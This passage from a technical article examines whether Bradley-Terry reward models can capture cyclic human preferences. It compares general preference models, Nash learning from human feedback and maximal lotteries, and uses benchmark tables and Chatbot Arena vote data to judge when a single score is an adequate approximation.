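Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences, but both assumptions describe populations that Bradley-Terry fits exactly. In the Luce model, the share of people who rank answer $i$ above answer $j$ is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, which is Bradley-Terry with scores of $\log\lambda$. Under impartial culture, every pair splits evenly, so all scores are equal. The cycles appear because a panel of annotators is a small sample. If two-thirds of people prefer $i$ to $j$, a majority of a three-person panel will prefer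 $j$ 26% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% of the time for a panel of 101. A real population could still be divided like the three annotators above, but the theorem gives no reason to think that most are.

Data from real groups contain few cycles. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) examined several elections, a set of joke ratings and results from a fighting game, and found that very few groups of three options formed a cycle in most of the datasets. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found a cycle among RWKV, ChatGLM and GPT4All in human votes on early chatbots from Chatbot Arena, but one chatbot still beat all the others.

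### When there is no cycle

A single score can also rank one answer above another that most people prefer, even when the majority preferences form a consistent ranking. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks answers by their average win rate, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, but red beats green by five to nothing. Red therefore wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and blue only 6, so red gets the highest score, though blue would come first if green were removed.

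Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a failure, because three of the five people like blue best. Someone could also defend red as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last. The comparisons don't show whether the three people strongly prefer blue or the other two strongly dislike it. It is more worrying that red's lead depends on green, an option nobody would choose over red.

*AnyRank* (2026) gives another example, in which one of an agent's policies always earns a reward of 0.85 and another earns 1 with a 70% chance and 0 otherwise. The steady policy has the higher average, but the risky one does better in 70% of head-to-head comparisons, so Bradley-Terry ranks it first however much data it gets. That ranking correctly reflects which policy wins more often, but it is a mistake to use it to judge which has the higher average reward.

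### Scores for pairs instead of single answers

A learner can avoid assuming a scale by fitting a version of Shafer's two-place function $v(x,y)$. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, do this with what they call the General Preference Model. In its simplest form, a neural network gives each answer two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the log-odds that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ are

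$$s(i,j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

Swapping the answers reverses the sign. If $b$ is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes $a_i - a_j$, which is Bradley-Terry.

We can draw each answer as an arrow from the origin to the point $(a,b)$. An answer beats every other whose arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Three arrows of length 1, spaced a third of a turn apart, form a cycle in which each answer beats the next 70% of the time (log-odds of 0.87). Giving each answer a longer list of numbers adds more terms of the same kind, and with enough terms the model can represent any pattern of pairwise choices while processing each answer only once. A model that reads two answers together can also represent cycles, but it needs a separate calculation for every pair, and its choice may depend on which answer comes first.

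The simple version has trouble with an answer that beats all the members of a cycle. Their arrows would all have to lie within the same half-turn, and arrows within a half-turn always form a ranking. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that adding more numbers helps with particular cycles, but that no fixed quantity is enough for every cycle. They therefore add an ordinary score to the formula:

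$$s(i,j) = \big(r_i - r_j\big) + \text{cyclic part}(i,j).$$

Singh and Davidov used a decomposition of this form to test for misfit. An answer with a high enough $r$ beats all the others, whatever cycle they form.

### Gains on constructed cycles

Zhang and colleagues built artificial preference cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which answers have separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. On new pairs from the same data, their model predicted 100% of the choices, while Bradley-Terry predicted between 50% and 63%. They compare Bradley-Terry's performance to random guessing, but it could have predicted at most 67%, because any ranking contradicts at least one choice in a cycle of three.

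Huang and colleagues constructed harder sets, in which one answer beats three others that form a cycle. The models first learned which answer was best, which raised their accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. The model with a separate score learned faster and reached higher accuracy than the General Preference Model. However, the version of the General Preference Model with only two numbers per answer never learned the cycle.

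These experiments confirm that the models can represent what they were designed to represent. They don't show how often human preferences have that structure.

### Gains on ordinary comparisons

The improvements are much smaller on standard tests of reward models, especially with larger networks:

| Test and size of network | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Score plus cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
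| RewardBench, 2 billion parameters | 74.9 | 82.3 | – |
| RewardBench, 8 billion | 90.6 | 91.9 | – |
| RewardBench 2, 2 billion | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| RewardBench 2, 8 billion | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

Each figure is the best among the versions tested, which slightly favours the two richer models because they have more versions. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, removing a supposedly useful component sometimes raised the score, once by 0.6 points. A gain of about one point could therefore depend on how many versions were tested and which components they included.

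The gain of 7.4 points on RewardBench is harder to dismiss, but cyclic preferences in the test can't explain it. Each RewardBench question has one better and one worse answer, so a model that gives each answer a single score could get every question right. The richer model may have been easier to train, or may have generalised better from its training examples.

Human votes provide a more direct test. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models. A general preference model with four extra numbers per language model barely improved predictions of new votes, lowering log loss per vote by at most 0.0002 from about 1.05 under Bradley-Terry. It did worse than Bradley-Terry on pairings of language models that were missing from the training data.

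Bradley-Terry does fail on these votes in another way, because votes between closely related models are more one-sided than their scores predict. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. For versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as a single scale predicts. This may happen because near-copies share most of their features, so voters judge them on the few details that differ. To correct for this, Bakshi and colleagues added four to six numbers that describe how closely models are related or how similar their answers are. This predicted new votes better than the general preference model, which can fit any departure from a single scale, although most of the gain came from predicting ties.

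### Policies that no rival can beat

Fitting a cycle correctly leaves the developer without a score to maximise. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes looking for a policy that does well against every other policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that an annotator prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. This treats training as a game between two language models. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither model can gain by changing its policy. In the 70% cycle, the solution gives each answer a third of the time. A policy that always gives A would face A, B and C equally often and win 50%, 70% and 30% of the time, an average of 50%. With enough data, doubling the comparisons of A and B does not change the solution.

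Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this approach amounts to a voting rule called a maximal lottery, the same idea as Fishburn's lottery over hotel rooms. If one answer beats every other by majority, the lottery always gives that answer, so it would choose blue in the five-person example, with or without green. Liu and colleagues show that a cycle matters only if no answer beats all the rest. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats them by 53%, 52% and 51%, so the equilibrium policy always gives the fourth.

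They present the random choice among answers as a way to preserve minority preferences. It does so only when no answer beats every other by majority. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer, and the other 49% never get theirs. Even in a cycle, a lottery may be a poor response to disagreement. The annotators who care about accuracy, brevity and warmth would each get their favourite a third of the time. If the developer could model their separate orderings and tell which kind of user was asking, each group could get its favourite every time.

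The equilibrium also depends on how the developer measures the margin of a win. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 90%. In a cycle of three, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If margins are differences in win rates, the policy gives A 29% of the time, B 57% and C 14%. Zhang and colleagues use log-odds instead, which would give 25%, 64% and 12%. Neither measure is obviously right, because neither shows how strongly anyone prefers an answer.

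The practical evidence for these methods comes largely from tests judged by other language models. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* tested its method on text summaries, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to compare a trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own. Their General Preference Model, with 2 billion parameters and their own training method, raised the final win rate from 44.2% to 48.3%. But the average answer also grew from 2,151 to 2,582 tokens, so learning to write longer answers could explain the improvement. After a correction for length, the win rate fell from 42.2% to 37.7%. Huang and colleagues report better results from a method that relies more on the ordinary score early in training. It won 46.8% of comparisons on a set of difficult prompts, against 40.9% for a Bradley-Terry baseline, again with a language model as judge.

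### What the extra structure costs

The simplest General Preference Model has about twice as many free parameters as Bradley-Terry, and versions with longer vectors have more. The extra parameters can fit annotators' errors as well as their preferences. For example, annotators who guess between equally good answers will sometimes produce a cycle by chance, and a flexible learner may treat it as a real preference.

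Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, measured the value of limiting this freedom in a simulation where the two-number model was correct. They compared finding the best single ranking directly from the observed choice rates with fitting the two-number model first. Fitting the model first gave a better ranking in 69% of cases with 4 comparisons per pair, and in 86% with 64. So the correct, simpler model was still a better guide than the raw rates at 64 comparisons per pair, which is far more than reward models usually get.

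A developer who must produce a single ranking from cyclic preferences can choose the one under which the preferences are most likely. This means minimising the total log-odds of the majorities that the ranking contradicts. In the 70% cycle, this criterion leaves ABC, BCA and CAB tied, because each contradicts one majority. The ranking ACB, which Bradley-Terry produced from uneven data, is among the worst. Finding the best ranking is computationally hard in general, but Liu, Chen and Yan solve the problem exactly for the two-number model by sorting the answers' arrows by angle and finding where to cut the circle.

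Some cycles may also come from how the question is asked. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that cycles in language models' judgments were strongly associated with how much the judgments depended on the order of the answers. Developers who train on such judgments should compare the results from both orders before adding a cyclic part to the reward model.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that a simple method of training a model by having it compete with itself may be unstable, and proposes a modified version to stabilise it. The cyclic part of a fitted model is hard to interpret. For it to contain only cycles in Huang and colleagues' method, the numbers behind it must average zero. In one trained model they averaged 0.13 and −0.51, so the cyclic part probably included some of the ordinary ranking.

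### When one score is a harmless approximation

With three answers, the fitted gap between any two always lies between the log-odds from their direct comparisons and the log-odds implied by their comparisons with the third. Uneven data collection can therefore change which of the two ranks higher exactly when these log-odds have opposite signs. If they have the same sign, it can change only the size of the gap.

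In the earlier snack data, the direct log-odds for KitKat over fruit snacks are 0.45, and the route through M&M's gives $1.66 + 0.32 = 1.98$, so KitKat ranks above fruit however often people compared each pair. For M&M's over fruit, the direct log-odds are 0.32, but the route through KitKat gives $-1.66 + 0.45 = -1.21$, so their order depends on which pairs people compared most. A developer can therefore safely use one score per snack to find the favourite, but should look at the direct comparisons to decide between M&M's and fruit.

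For larger sets, a developer can give some pairs more weight, fit the scores again and see whether the top answers change. If a scale is correct and there is plenty of data, reweighting should make almost no difference. A stable ranking gives only the order of the answers, so it doesn't justify treating the gaps between their scores as strengths of preference.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses Bradley-Terry in this way, as a smooth approximation, and acknowledges that the preferences are partly cyclic. It tries to find inconsistent labels before they dominate training. Its combination of human labels, language models and retrieved examples agreed with human judgments 93% of the time on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. So part of the inconsistency in such data is probably labelling error, which a single score should not reflect.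 But the same cleaning may also remove real disagreement between groups of people.

The approximation works well for the Arena leaderboard. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, and when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for relatedness, no model moved by more than 8 points on the Elo scale. A 100-point gap on that scale corresponds to a win rate of 64%. The approximation is worse for a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one, because the scores put those odds about 9% too close to even. In simulations based on the fitted votes, about 260 votes between the two versions were enough to measure that win rate to within 3 percentage points. Using votes that compared them with other models left an error of 2.5 percentage points, no matter how many votes there were.
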